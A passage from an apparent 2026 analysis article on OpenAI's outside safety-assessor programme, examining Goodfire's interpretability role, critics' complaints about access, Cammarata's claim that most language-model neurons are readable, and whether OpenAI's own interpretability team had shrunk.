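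Apollo also has the right to explain publicly how any redactions affect its conclusions. It is unclear whether Goodfire could tell anyone outside OpenAI if it found something alarming in a training run. In September OpenAI had set out principles for outside assessors that included time to fix a problem before publication, which is much less restrictive than a veto, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026).

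Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) called the details of Goodfire's assessment the vaguest of the four. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) Mowshowitz thought it looked a lot like contract work, though he was glad that OpenAI was getting more help with interpretability. Contract work is probably the right description, because debugging a training run can make a model more useful as well as safer, and Goodfire's business depends on selling that service to AI developers.

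Critics also objected to the terms of the whole programme. Altman had promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. As long as Goodfire gets the models and training data it needs, these limits matter less for it than for groups that are supposed to hold OpenAI to account, because its job is to help OpenAI's researchers.

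### The neurons that interested Altman

During the talks, Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Cammarata's main claim, published in October 2026, is that the neurons of large language models are already mostly readable, so researchers may not need to untangle them first with tools such as sparse autoencoders.

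In his best-known estimate, from a preliminary audit of the Chinese company Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata finds that about 90% of its "neuron poles" have one main function, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related functions, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, and has promised the details in a companion paper.

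A pole is one of the two signs, positive or negative, that a neuron's activation can take. Neurons in the image model InceptionV1 couldn't go below zero. In Qwen3-32B, each MLP neuron multiplies two numbers:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the neuron's input, and $g$ and $u$ are two sets of weights. SiLU is a smoother version of ReLU that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks most negative ones towards zero. The first factor therefore determines whether the neuron fires, and the second determines the sign of its activation. If $g \cdot x$ is 3, the activation is about +5.7 when $u \cdot x$ is 2 and about −5.7 when it is −2. The two signs push the later layers in opposite directions, so it is reasonable to describe each separately.

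Counting poles makes the result look tidier than counting neurons would. A neuron that responded to recipes when positive and to contracts when negative would count as two clean poles, although it has two unrelated jobs. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent of each other, about 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole. That would still be far more than most of the field expected.

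Cammarata explains neurons that seem to mix concepts through "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one meaning and gains others, each close to something it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think the neuron had two unrelated meanings. Under superposition, by contrast, the same neuron would represent concepts that really are unrelated.

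He also looked again at the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cats and the fronts of cars, which had helped convince the field that neurons are polysemantic. He now thinks it detects a V shape, and that the network has more than a hundred neurons that detect a pose or shape shared by different objects.

Another of his examples is better evidence. In a frontier language model, he found a neuron that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses in Base64, an encoding that makes text look like gibberish. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too. He had his explanation before he checked the strange cases, and it covered them. With the cat neuron, he looked at the images first and then thought of a description that fitted them, which is much easier.

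A broad enough description can make almost any set of examples look like one concept. OpenAI's 2023 neuron explanations had this problem. A stricter audit would test Cammarata's descriptions on new text and by changing the neurons, as Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's explanations. Independent work gives the general claim some support, since Arora and colleagues had already traced circuits through the ordinary neurons of dense models.

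Even an accurate label for every neuron wouldn't explain how the neurons work together. Cammarata responds that, as in a jigsaw puzzle, understanding some neurons makes the others easier to understand, because each one limits what its neighbours could mean. He therefore thinks it may be easier to map a whole network than to look for one concept such as deception, which probably consists of many smaller parts. He also suggests that this approach might be most of what interpretability needs, though he calls that idea highly speculative.

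### Historic, or fine?

The strongest praise came from OpenAI employees who don't work on interpretability. Dean W. Ball wrote that it might be "one of the most important single days in deep learning history". An employee who posts as roon thought people might remember it as a major moment in science, and that alignment could start to become a normal science. Leo Gao and other interpretability researchers were much more reserved.

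Mowshowitz considered the work solid and important but partly overstated, and warned that the increase from 1.7% of neurons to 90% was not a like-for-like comparison. He didn't think the work meant that interpretability would soon be solved, let alone alignment.

The specialists' caution deserves more weight, since they know how often convincing explanations of neurons have failed stricter tests. But they aren't neutral. Gao has spent years on sparse autoencoders and weight-sparse models, which would be less necessary if ordinary neurons were readable, and Cammarata works for a company that sells interpretability tools.

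The split also suggests that the push for a deal with Goodfire may have come from OpenAI's leaders rather than its interpretability researchers. According to The Information, Altman himself was taken with Cammarata's work, and roon wrote that Cammarata had told him about the breakthroughs before they were public. If the leaders did push for the deal, the talks show that they wanted more interpretability, but not that the team had asked for help.

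### A missing team or a small one?

OpenAI may have made the agreement because it no longer had enough interpretability researchers of its own. Dan Mossing, who led the team, had gone to Anthropic by May, and OpenAI's output of interpretability papers had nearly stopped. A few months later, its staff were struggling to explain the summer's breaches. If the report about the price is right, at least one senior executive thought it worth more than $5 billion to bring Goodfire's people and tools into the company. That would be strange if OpenAI could already do the same work at the scale it wanted. The price could also have reflected Goodfire's expected sales to other developers, or a wish to keep its technology from them.

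OpenAI may instead have been adding to a team that was still active. Its researchers had already done something close to model forensics in 2025, when they studied the toxic persona and traced bad answers to individual latents. OpenAI also needs people to train new activation classifiers for each model.

The other three assessors' assignments support this second reading, because they cover work that OpenAI clearly does itself. Transluce, for example, will review alignment tests that OpenAI's staff have already written and run. OpenAI also had reasons unrelated to staffing to invite outsiders, including Altman's September pledge and the White House accord on AI safety that the company had signed. But those reasons explain Goodfire's role less well than the other assessors' roles, since work done mainly for OpenAI's own researchers does little for public accountability.

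The evidence suggests that OpenAI had a small working interpretability team rather than none. It had about a dozen researchers in 2025, enough to study a few behaviours in depth and help with classifiers. They would probably have struggled to follow every large training run as well, particularly after losing their leader.

Joint publications would help show whether OpenAI lacked the people to do this work itself. A shortage would be more likely if most authors came from Goodfire and OpenAI's team published nothing of its own, and less likely if several OpenAI interpretability researchers were among the main authors. It also matters who receives Goodfire's findings each week, because "internal OpenAI researchers" could mean an interpretability team or simply the people who train the models. The clearest evidence would be whether OpenAI's own staff keep monitoring the internals of new models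 after Goodfire's researchers leave. If they do, the company has the capacity itself, whether it had it all along or built it with Goodfire's help.
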